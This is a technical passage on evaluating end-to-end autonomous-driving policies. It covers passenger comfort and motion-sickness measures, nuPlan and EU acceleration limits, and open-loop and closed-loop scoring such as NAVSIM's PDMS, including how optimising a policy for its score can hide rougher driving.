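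Other studies have used whole manoeuvres instead of isolated pushes. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, had people ride through 24 simulated British road sections with three automated driving styles, then drive the route themselves. Lateral and rotational motion affected comfort more than braking and acceleration did, which agrees with de Winkel's finding on direction. People were also more comfortable when the car's speed, jerk and position in the lane resembled their own driving, which is difficult to achieve in a robotaxi because its passengers drive differently from one another.

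*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and Madigan, 2024) compared steady braking on a test track with two profiles that slowed the car in steps. The 36 participants rated all three positively. They seemed to prefer steady braking for a stop sign, but most often chose one of the stepped profiles as their overall favourite, describing it as gentler and calmer. Once braking is reasonably gentle, the choice of profile seems to be a matter of taste.

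### Motion sickness

Motion sickness builds over many minutes of mild motion, while discomfort from a hard stop passes in seconds. It probably arises when the motion a passenger sees doesn't match the motion the inner ear senses, so looking at a screen is riskier than watching the road. Drivers rarely get sick, but 46% of passengers do, according to an earlier study cited by Irmak, de Winkel and Happee (2025) in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, cite an estimate that 6–10% of American adults riding in fully automated vehicles would feel some sickness often or always. The figures are compatible because many people get sick only occasionally.

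Irmak and colleagues drove 22 people around Delft for up to an hour while the passengers read from a laptop in the back seat. Longitudinal acceleration was concentrated between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz, or one cycle every 25 to 100 seconds, which is roughly the rhythm of pulling away from one junction and stopping at the next. Lateral motion extended up to 0.1 Hz, and vertical motion was too slight at these low frequencies to matter much. A car could therefore keep every stop gentle and still make a passenger who is reading sick by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

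The usual summary of this exposure is the motion sickness dose value, also from ISO 2631:

$$MSDV = \left[\int_0^T a_f(t)^2\,dt\right]^{1/2}$$

where $a_f(t)$ is the acceleration after a filter that emphasises slow, sickness-inducing motion. Because the formula adds up exposure instead of averaging it, a journey with the same motion that lasts four times as long gives twice the dose. The standard designed the measure for vertical motion between 0.1 and 0.5 Hz, as on a ship, and engineers have adapted it to horizontal motion in cars. Most of the motion that Irmak and colleagues recorded was slower than that range, so the standard filter would largely discount it. Their recordings do not show which of these frequencies made people sick, and a developer should check the dose value against passengers' reports before relying on it.

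Researchers already use the dose value to compare learned driving policies. In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a reinforcement learning policy with a conventional controller and reduced the dose by 65.87% compared with the best alternative they tested. They used a simulated roundabout with no passengers, so the result shows smoother motion but only suggests less sickness.

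A developer who wants direct evidence could adapt the method of Kim and colleagues, who recruited 24 women with at least average susceptibility and scheduled each for 13 half-hour drives on different days. Professional drivers followed set profiles. Nine drives had braking of about 1 to 2 m/s² and jerk of 0.7 to 6.5 m/s³, and the other four had stronger acceleration. Passengers watched videos behind curtains and rated themselves every two minutes on the Misery Scale, which runs from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting), with nausea starting at 6. Some became nauseated during the drives with stronger acceleration. The choice of participants and the curtains made sickness more likely, so the proportion who fell ill would not apply to ordinary passengers, but a developer could use the same design to compare two versions of a driving policy.

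### nuPlan's comfort check

Much research on driving policies measures comfort with a check from nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software built on recorded human driving. The documentation by nuPlan (2023) lists limits on six quantities:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
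| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Magnitude of the total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

Except for longitudinal acceleration, each limit applies equally in both directions. A drive counts as comfortable only if all six quantities stay within their limits throughout. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the same acceleration and jerk limits to assess a learned planner, and Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* applies them in open-source driving software. The limits also form a small part of the score in NAVSIM, a popular benchmark for planned trajectories.

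nuPlan set the thresholds by examining a dataset of expert trajectories. Passengers did not rate those drives, so a pass means that the car moved within the range of skilled human driving, and nothing more. The braking limit is almost twice the level that de Winkel's participants called terrible. The limits also treat direction the wrong way round for comfort, since they allow more lateral acceleration than braking although passengers tolerate less of it. The car that took the 20-metre bend at 30 km/h would pass easily. To keep lateral acceleration at the 0.98 m/s² that de Winkel's participants found just acceptable, it would have to slow to 16 km/h, which is slower than most human drivers would go. A sensible limit for a taxi probably lies somewhere in between.

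The check can't detect motion sickness either, because nuPlan's simulations last at most 15 seconds, less than one cycle of the slow longitudinal motion that Irmak and colleagues recorded. Its results also depend on how it is implemented. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out that nuPlan calibrated its limits for data recorded ten times a second and smoothed in a particular way. They add that another benchmark, Bench2Drive, copied the limits with errors and ended up rewarding cars for standing still.

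### Legal duties and product choices

In the EU, the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets numerical limits for vehicles intended to carry standing or unrestrained passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, such a vehicle must not exceed a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² or a rate of change of 5 m/s³. The combined figure is

$$a_{hor} = \sqrt{a_{lon}^2 + a_{lat}^2}$$

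so a shuttle that brakes at 2.0 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² reaches 2.5 m/s² and breaks the limit, even though neither part would do so alone. The regulation allows higher values where the risk to occupants and other road users justifies them, as in an emergency.

A separate rule covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which a car that cannot continue brings itself to a safe stop. The system must aim to keep deceleration to at most 4.0 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. Braking at 4.0 m/s² is uncomfortable, but the manoeuvre should be rare, and the limit gives drivers behind time to react. The European Commission's amendments of March 2026 left both rules unchanged.

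The regulation sets no acceleration or jerk limit for belted passengers in normal driving, so a robotaxi developer that adopts nuPlan's or any other thresholds is making a product choice. The developer can reasonably choose gentler driving for a service whose passengers read or work than for a car whose owner has asked for brisk driving.

Product limits are more useful as rates than as a single maximum, because passengers judge a ride by how often it is unpleasant as well as by its worst moment. A developer might require that 99% of routine stops keep deceleration below 2 m/s² and jerk below 4 m/s³, and that fewer than one in 20 passengers who read for half an hour become nauseated. These figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to test them with its own passengers. The safety case should record which limits are legal duties, because a product team can later relax its own comfort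 targets but not the legal limits.

### Stopping from 12 m/s

The choice of braking limit determines how early the policy has to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, when it has to stop for a red light. Its deceleration rises steadily to a peak $A$ over a ramp time $t_r$, stays there, and falls away over the same time as the car comes to rest. The jerk during each ramp is $A/t_r$, and the stopping distance from the moment braking starts is

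$$d = \frac{v^2}{2A} + \frac{v\,t_r}{2}$$

| Peak deceleration | Ramp time | Jerk | Distance | nuPlan's limits | EU limits for standing passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 2 m/s³ | 42 m | Pass | Pass |
| 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 4 m/s³ | 39 m | Pass | Pass |
| 2 m/s² | 0.25 s | 8 m/s³ | 37.5 m | Fails on jerk | Fails on jerk |
| 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 4 m/s³ | 24 m | Pass | Fails on acceleration |
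| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s³ | 21 m | Fails on jerk | Fails on both |

These jerk values are before smoothing, which would lower the measured figures for the shortest ramps. With a quarter-second ramp, the 2 m/s² stop meets both acceleration limits but exceeds both jerk limits. Doubling the ramp time brings jerk within both limits and adds only 1.5 metres to the stopping distance, so there is little reason to brake so abruptly in a routine stop. Reducing the peak from 4 to 2 m/s² is much more demanding. With a one-second ramp, it adds 18 metres, and the policy has to detect the need to stop while the vehicle is still 42 metres away.

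The car's deceleration also needs to decrease gradually at the end of a stop. If the policy holds a deceleration of 2 m/s² until the wheels stop, it drops to zero almost instantly, which makes passengers' heads nod. Skilled drivers ease off the brake just before stopping, and a policy that imitates them may learn to do the same.

### When safety overrides comfort

A comfort limit that applied in every situation would be dangerous. In the van scene, a car that braked as the EU regulation assumes would stop well short of the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If it reacted just as quickly but kept to nuPlan's limits on deceleration and jerk, it would need almost 22 metres to stop and would hit her at about 13 km/h.

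*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost et al., 2026) shows the same conflict in learned policies. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator, with and without comfort limits built into the available actions. Without limits, 0.48% of the simulated vehicles collided. When the researchers' best method for enforcing limits kept every action within the range of aggressive human driving, 1.65% collided. Tightening the limits to what seated passengers find normal raised the rate to 2.27%.

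Part of this increase is an artefact of the simulator. The unrestricted policies avoided collisions by swerving and braking at the last second, with jerk that reached about 46 times the aggressive limit, which no real car could reproduce. The further rise under the tighter limits is more informative, because those limits prevented braking that a real car can do but its passengers would find uncomfortable. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that passenger comfort directly constrains defensive reactions.

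Developers can handle the conflict by adding a penalty for harsh motion to the reward, or by setting a hard limit with an exception for emergencies. Rothenhäusler and colleagues criticise penalties because the policy will still accept a harsh manoeuvre whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. The policy should do this to avoid a pedestrian, but a penalty cannot guarantee a gentle ride the rest of the time. A hard limit can guarantee one if the car can reliably detect when an emergency has begun. A modular planner can have an explicit emergency mode, but an end-to-end policy may have no internal signal that corresponds to one, so the developer would need a separate check to lift the limit.

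The same exception has to apply when scoring tests. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that nuPlan's thresholds reflect ordinary driving, while Bench2Drive consists of unusual scenarios where the right response is often to brake hard or swerve sharply. A comfort score that includes those moments penalises the policy for reacting correctly. Testers should report emergency manoeuvres separately from routine driving, and judge them first by whether they prevented or reduced harm.

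A hard stop that saves a pedestrian may throw a standing passenger to the floor. The EU rule therefore makes the exception depend on the risk to both. A shuttle operator can reduce this conflict by driving more slowly where people may step into the road, or by requiring passengers to sit and wear belts.

### Harsh braking and poor anticipation

An emergency exception also excuses hard braking caused by a poor policy, because almost any late stop looks necessary at the moment it happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a stationary queue that has been visible from 60 metres away. Braking at once requires an average deceleration of only 1.2 m/s², but waiting until the queue is 20 metres away raises that to 3.6 m/s². By then braking hard is the right thing to do, but only because the car failed to start braking more than three seconds earlier.

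Reinforcement learning can produce late braking if the reward does not discourage it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used simple rewards, such as for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, so a policy that braked at the last moment could score as well as one that slowed early. In the EU, late braking can also be a legal problem, because the 2022 regulation requires anticipatory behaviour that keeps the car's longitudinal motion stable and "low-dynamic". Frequent harsh braking in routine traffic is evidence that a system does not meet that requirement, even if every passenger is belted and nobody is hurt.

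To distinguish late braking from a real emergency, a reviewer can find the first moment in the recording when the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible. If gentle braking from that point would have been enough, the policy reacted late. If a child ran out from behind a wall with no warning, the hard stop was probably unavoidable, although a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. If there was no hazard, the policy or a separate safety layer braked unnecessarily, which is uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous for anyone following closely.

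A low rate of harsh braking is good evidence of anticipation only if the car also keeps safe distances. A policy that fails to notice pedestrians will also give a smooth ride, because it doesn't brake for them. Developers should therefore track harsh stops per thousand kilometres alongside the number of times that time to collision (TTC) fell below a set threshold. If an update reduces harsh stops but increases the number of low-TTC events, the car has become more comfortable by taking more risks.

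## Scoring planned trajectories on recorded drives

The cheapest test of a driving policy uses recordings of human driving. Developers give the policy the camera images from one moment in a drive and score the trajectory it plans for the next few seconds. This test is called open-loop because the plan doesn't affect what the policy sees next. It needs neither a car nor a realistic camera simulator, so developers can run it on thousands of scenes after every training run.

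The plan may be the only output of an end-to-end policy that engineers can score, so the scoring formula matters more than it does for a modular stack, whose parts they can also test separately.

### Distance from the human's path

For years researchers scored a plan mainly by its distance from the path the human drove. The usual measure is the average displacement error:

$$ADE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i\rVert$$

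where $\hat{p}_i$ is the planned position at the $i$-th moment, $p_i$ is the human's position at the same moment, and $N$ is the number of moments compared.

This measure treats errors in every direction as equally bad. Suppose the human driver in the van scene stopped one metre short of the pedestrian. A plan that stops three metres short of her ends two metres from where the driver stopped. A plan that ends half a metre beyond her is 1.5 metres from that point, so its final position scores better even though the car hits her.

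In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared each network's error on recorded drives with how well it drove. The two were only weakly related, and networks with the same error could drive very differently. An average ignores the order of the errors. Small errors that alternate between left and right make the car wobble within its lane, while errors of the same size that always go left take it off the road.

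*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that used no camera or lidar data. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and whether to turn. On nuScenes, a dataset recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Most of the recorded driving was nearly straight, so continuing the current motion was usually a good guess. The turn instruction also revealed part of the correct path, because it was based on where the human drove over the next three seconds. Despite its low error, the network had no way to detect a pedestrian in its path. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) removed the past trajectory from the network's inputs, in case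 it also revealed the correct path, and still found that the car's own motion dominated the results.

Results from newer policies also give little support for using distance error to predict driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven policies. UniAD had the lowest distance error but the second-worst driving score in simulation. The rank correlation across the policies was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a better driving score. With only seven policies, that correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

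Distance from the recorded trajectory has some value as a measure on difficult scenes. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used more varied driving than nuScenes, a blind network had both the highest error and the worst closed-loop results. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weighted errors by uncertainty and raised the correlation with simulated driving to 0.69, 0.08 higher than earlier measures. This improvement is useful, but the measure still leaves out much of what makes one policy drive better than another.

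### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores what would happen if the car tried to follow the plan. Its scenes come from nuPlan's recordings. Before filtering, a simulated car that just held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, and human drivers scored 91. To exclude easy scenes, the benchmark leaves out those in which the simple car scored above 80. It also leaves out those in which the human scored below 80, to filter out labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the simple car scored 22 and the humans 95.

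In each scene, the policy receives camera images, laser range data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. The instruction comes from the map, so it doesn't reveal the human's path. The policy outputs one four-second trajectory and cannot revise it.

A simulated car then tries to follow that trajectory. Ten times a second, a tracking controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) sets the steering and acceleration, and a simple motion model calculates where the car goes. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. NAVSIM computes five subscores from the simulated motion, which can differ from the planned trajectory.

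| Subscore | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Whether the car hits something and is to blame | 0 for a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Whether the car stays on the road | 0 or 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, compared with a rule-based planner that knows where everything is | 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether TTC stays above a threshold | 0 or 1 |
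| Comfort (C) | Whether the motion stays within nuPlan's limits | 0 or 1 |

The predictive driver model score (PDMS) combines them:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC and DAC act as gates, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. Suppose a policy in the van scene makes 80% of the progress of the rule-based planner:

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
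|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows smoothly for the pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917 |
| Avoids her but fails the comfort check | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | (4 + 5 + 0) / 12 = 0.750 |
| Hits her | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Failing the comfort check lowers the score by 0.167, the same as losing 40 percentage points of progress. A stationary car that should have moved off would score 0.583, because it gets full marks for everything except progress.

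Researchers report the average over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100, which can conceal a serious failure. If a policy scored 0.917 in 99 scenes and zero in one where it hit a pedestrian, its average would be 0.908, less than one point lower on the 100-point scale. Readers also cannot recover the average score from the average subscores, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns. If one plan causes a collision and another leaves the road, both score zero, but multiplying the average NC of 0.5 by the average DAC of 0.5 would give 0.25 before the other terms are included.

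PDMS predicts planners' scores in closed-loop simulation much better than a distance-based score does. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners and found that PDMS followed closed-loop scores more closely for every type of planner. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM results and results on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, using eight policies tested on both. SafeDrive was an exception. It had the best collision, road and TTC subscores but came fifth in simulation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution that Bench2Drive penalises more heavily than NAVSIM does.

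Replayed traffic can also make an aggressive plan look safe. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle still follows its recorded path, so NAVSIM doesn't show whether the other driver would have braked hard or swerved.

The best policies now score about as well as people. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR, and 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. The humans lose points almost entirely for making less progress than the reference planner, so the similar scores do not show that DrivoR is about as safe as they are.

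### What NAVSIM v2 adds

A policy that always plans from a human driver's position never has to correct its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, addressed this by adding a second stage to the test in NAVSIM v2. The first stage resembles the original test, except that surrounding vehicles now react to the car according to simple rules, while pedestrians still replay their recorded movements.

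The second stage of NAVSIM v2 uses camera images rendered from a three-dimensional reconstruction of each scene, at positions around where the human driver was after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The policy plans again from each position. NAVSIM v2 averages the scores of these plans, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan took the car, and multiplies the average by the first-stage score. A policy makes 13 plans per scene on average, compared with 80 in an eight-second nuPlan simulation.

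Each stage uses an extended score:

$$EPDMS = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TLC) are new gates, and LK measures lane keeping. History comfort (HC) evaluates the planned motion together with the car's recent motion, so a plan that starts with a jolt can fail. Extended comfort (EC) checks whether successive plans contain similar motion.

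NAVSIM v2 also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This is sensible when the driver had to cross the centre line to pass a parked van. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes too.

The second stage is much harder. One planner scored 62.3 on the original images, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, and 44.2 from the shifted positions. The small drop on the rendered copies suggests that the rendering was good enough, and the large drop from the shifted positions suggests that the planner handled small changes in position poorly. DrivoR scored 54.5 on the March 2026 leaderboard. This score can't be compared with its score on the original benchmark, because v2 uses harder scenes and multiplies two scores.

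Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. The comparison left out the added terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, so it does not validate them. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts how a real car will drive.

### Training a policy on its own test score

PDMS gives a number for any plan, so developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens to driving scores.

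One study compared pairs of published planners. In most pairs, one version was trained by imitation and the other had further training to raise a driving score. The study ran both versions on the same scenes without retraining either. Alongside the score, it measured behaviour that the score might miss because the formula omits it, a pass/fail threshold hides it, or the tracking controller smooths it away.

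Driving on the wrong side of the road is an example of the first gap, because the original NAVSIM calculates direction compliance but gives it no weight. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of trajectories in 37 scenes. One trajectory in each pair followed the middle of the route. The other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side, and they used the map to confirm that it went against traffic. Both trajectories in each pair passed the collision and road gates, had identical time-to-collision and comfort subscores, and differed in progress by less than ten centimetres.

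The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, yet their average PDMS differed from that of the correct ones by only 0.000019. Making direction a gate, as v2 does, lowered their average score by 0.797 relative to the correct ones. The pairs were constructed to match in every other respect, so they prove that PDMS can fail to penalise wrong-way driving but do not show how often policies drive the wrong way. In both sizes of the ReCogDrive planner, though, direction compliance fell slightly after reinforcement learning while PDMS rose.

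Planners almost never fail the comfort check. Zhu and colleagues ran 24 planner configurations on 12,146 scenes, and only 410 of the 291,504 results (0.14%) failed. No planner can fail one of the check's six limits, because the motion model always outputs a lateral acceleration of zero. This is a significant gap, since passengers tolerate sideways motion least. Because the check is so lenient, near-perfect comfort scores are only weak evidence that policies learn smooth driving from people, which is how *NAVSIM* interpreted them.

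Plans can therefore become much rougher without scoring lower. Zhu and colleagues measured roughness in two ways. Heading jitter adds up abrupt changes in the planned direction. Smoothing displacement is the furthest that any planned point moves when a simple average smooths the path, and it was 0.099 metres for recorded human paths.

| Planner | PDMS before → after | Heading jitter (rad) | Smoothing displacement (m) |
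|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |

The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. In Qwen-Drive, most of the roughness was in the planned speed, not the shape of the path.

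The tracking controller helps explain why the score didn't fall. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's paths removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Replacing the pass/fail comfort check with a continuous scale did not remove v2's advantage over v1, because the scale still measured the motion after tracking.

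NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose more than any other planner's in the table and its plans also became smoother. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have kept it from learning jagged ones, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. It also started from a much lower score, so it had more real faults to correct. Optimising a policy for its test score can evidently improve its driving, but a developer needs other measures to tell whether it did.

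Most of the apparent gains disappeared on NAVSIM v2's full two-stage test. NoRD's combined score rose by 0.079, but the scores of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive changed by less than 0.01, with no statistically clear direction. Extended comfort fell sharply for these three planners. It is therefore harder to score well on the newer test with rough plans, at least for policies not yet trained on it.

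### When the gains reversed

Zhu and colleagues also had the policies drive in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each policy made a new plan every half second for four seconds. The 288 scenes were likely to cause failures, because another planner had failed in them. The researchers ran every scene with two execution interfaces, the software that turns a plan into motion. One was the tracking controller and motion model from NAVSIM. The other, called playback, placed the car exactly at its planned position and gave it the planned speed.

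The table shows the change in each planner's PDMS from optimisation. TOAD searches for a higher-scoring trajectory each time it plans, without changing DrivoR's network.

| Planner | Change with tracking controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

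For three of the five, training that improved driving under one interface made it much worse under the other. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes instead of 66 with the tracking controller, but in 111 instead of 26 with playback.

Repeated planning caused the damage. When Qwen-Drive followed its first plan for the full four seconds, switching interface changed the trained version's score by only 0.005. When it could replan, each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, by an average of 2.17 m/s under playback and 0.58 m/s under the tracking controller. In an earlier playback run, 83% of its plans included slowing down, but the next plan often replaced the slowdown before it happened. In one scene, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

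Playback is the less realistic interface because a real car cannot jump to a planned position, so these results do not mean that the trained versions would crash on a street. The scenes were also short and unusually difficult, and other road users in this comparison did not react. But the reversal shows that an improvement can depend on the particular pairing of network and controller. The gain may not carry over if a developer changes the controller or installs the same policy in a heavier vehicle.

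### What a score can screen out

Open-loop scoring is good at rejecting bad policies early because it can reveal when one drives off the road, hits something within four seconds or ignores its cameras. In NAVSIM, the blind network scored 65.6, while every policy with sensors scored over 83. NAVSIM gives the same deterministic policy identical results every time, so a developer can trace any new failure to a change in the policy. Small differences in the average score mean little, however, because training one network three times with different random seeds produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.56 points.

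A developer will learn more from the scores on individual scenes than from the average score. A sensible rule is to hold back any new version that scores zero in a scene its predecessor passed until an engineer examines the plan. If the score was also the training reward, the developer should judge the policy on measures the reward did not include, such as planned jitter and driving direction, and on scenes kept out of training.

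A PDMS or EPDMS score cannot show that a policy meets a safety criterion like the example robotaxi service's limit of one death in 25 million hours of driving. NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes last four seconds each, about 13.5 hours in total, so even a perfect score would provide almost no evidence about events that rare. Four-second plans also cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own errors over a whole journey.

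## Testing the policy in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the policy's plan, and the simulator generates new sensor data from wherever the car ends up. Each plan therefore affects where the car will be when the policy makes the next one, as it does in real traffic. Developers can run thousands of these simulated drives without endangering anyone, but the results depend on how realistic the sensor data is and on the software that connects the policy to the simulated car.

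### How a small steering error grows

Three hypothetical policies drive on a straight road, each making a new plan every half second. All three steer slightly too far to the right, so every plan adds a two-centimetre error. An open-loop test starts each plan from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so it measures the same error for all three.

In a closed-loop test, the result also depends on how the policy responds when the car is already off-centre:

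$$e_{k+1} = (1+g)\,e_k + \varepsilon$$

where $e_k$ is the car's distance from the middle of the lane after $k$ plans, $\varepsilon$ is the two-centimetre error, and $g$ is the fraction by which the existing offset grows or shrinks with each plan.

| Response to being off-centre | $g$ | Offset after 4 s | Offset after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back by a fifth of the offset | −0.2 | 8 cm | 10 cm |
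| Keeps the existing offset | 0 | 16 cm | 40 cm |
| Drifts out by another fifth | 0.2 | 33 cm | 3.7 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Under the policy that drifts outwards, the car crosses the lane line within 6.5 seconds, but it is still well inside the lane after four seconds, the length of a NAVSIM plan.

Imitation learning can cause this drift because the training data contains few off-centre views. Guan and colleagues note that ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving network, was also trained on artificially disturbed examples, much like those Bojarski and colleagues had used for steering. Timing errors can grow in the same way. A policy that brakes slightly late for a queue will approach it faster than the human drivers it learned from, and may respond worse as a result.

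### Building the test

A simulated drive repeats one cycle many times a second. The simulator generates camera images and other sensor data for the car's current position, and the policy plans a trajectory. A controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A vehicle model then calculates how the car moves, while a traffic model moves the other road users.

The traffic model should let other drivers react, for example by braking when the test car cuts in. But if every simulated driver gives way, a policy that relies on other people's caution will look safe, so some simulated drivers need to react late or not at all.

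Developers also have to justify their choice of scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes parts of UN Regulation 185, which divide scenarios into nominal, critical and failure situations. Manufacturers must explain how their selection covers the ODD and its boundaries, and set metrics and targets for that coverage. Foretellix sells software for this purpose and benefits if the task sounds demanding, but under the quoted wording, manufacturers cannot simply count simulated kilometres.

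To cover the van scene, a developer could vary the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, her walking speed and the light. Six car speeds, ten distances, five walking speeds and four light levels make 1,200 combinations. Testing them all shows which combinations the policy fails on, but not how often it would fail in traffic, because some are much more common than others. To estimate a failure rate, the developer has to randomly sample combinations in proportion to how often they occur on real streets.

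The example robotaxi service had a limit of two pedestrian deaths per 100 million hours. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close to each car once every 500 hours, and 2% of the resulting collisions are fatal. To stay within the limit, the policy can hit at most one in 2,000 of these pedestrians. If 6,000 randomly drawn runs of this scenario produce no collisions, the developer can be 95% confident that the simulated collision rate is no higher than about 3 in 6,000, or one in 2,000, which just meets the requirement. Meeting 6,000 such pedestrians on the road would take about three million hours. These figures are invented, and they leave no room for pedestrian deaths in any other scenario. The calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same way in the simulator as on the street.

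A simulator generates its random choices, such as how other drivers behave, from a starting number called a seed. Testers repeat each scenario with several seeds to see how much the result varies, and record the seeds so that they can reproduce a crash. UN Regulation No. 171 on supervised systems, published on EUR-Lex, recommends that manufacturers measure the variance of random models and be able to repeat a run exactly. Some policies are random too. Alpamayo-R1 generates motion from random noise, so to repeat a run, a tester needs its seed as well as the simulator's. In October 2026, Japan listed reproducibility among its concerns about end-to-end systems in a paper to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

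The main result on CARLA benchmarks is the driving score:

$$DS = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

where $N$ is the number of routes, $R_i$ is the share of route $i$ that the car completes, $p_j$ is the penalty factor for an infraction of type $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it occurs on that route. With a penalty factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, a policy that hits one and finishes the route still scores 50. Averaged over 220 routes, the collision costs less than a quarter of a point. Developers should therefore report collisions separately, by type and severity, alongside route completion and comfort.

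### Why an end-to-end policy needs simulated sensors

A planning module reads a list of objects, so a simulator can test it in the van scene with a few numbers, such as the positions, sizes and speeds of the van and the pedestrian. nuPlan's simulations work this way. The developer of a modular stack can then test perception separately on images. According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), these perception tests can be open-loop because they bypass planning and control.

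A simulator has to give an end-to-end policy images rather than a list of objects. Even UniAD, which displays the objects it tracks, passes learned vectors called queries between its modules, and a simulator can obtain these only by generating images and running the network's earlier layers on them. The 6,000 runs of the van scene last 15 seconds each, or 25 hours in total. With six cameras recording ten frames a second, the simulator would have to generate 5.4 million images.

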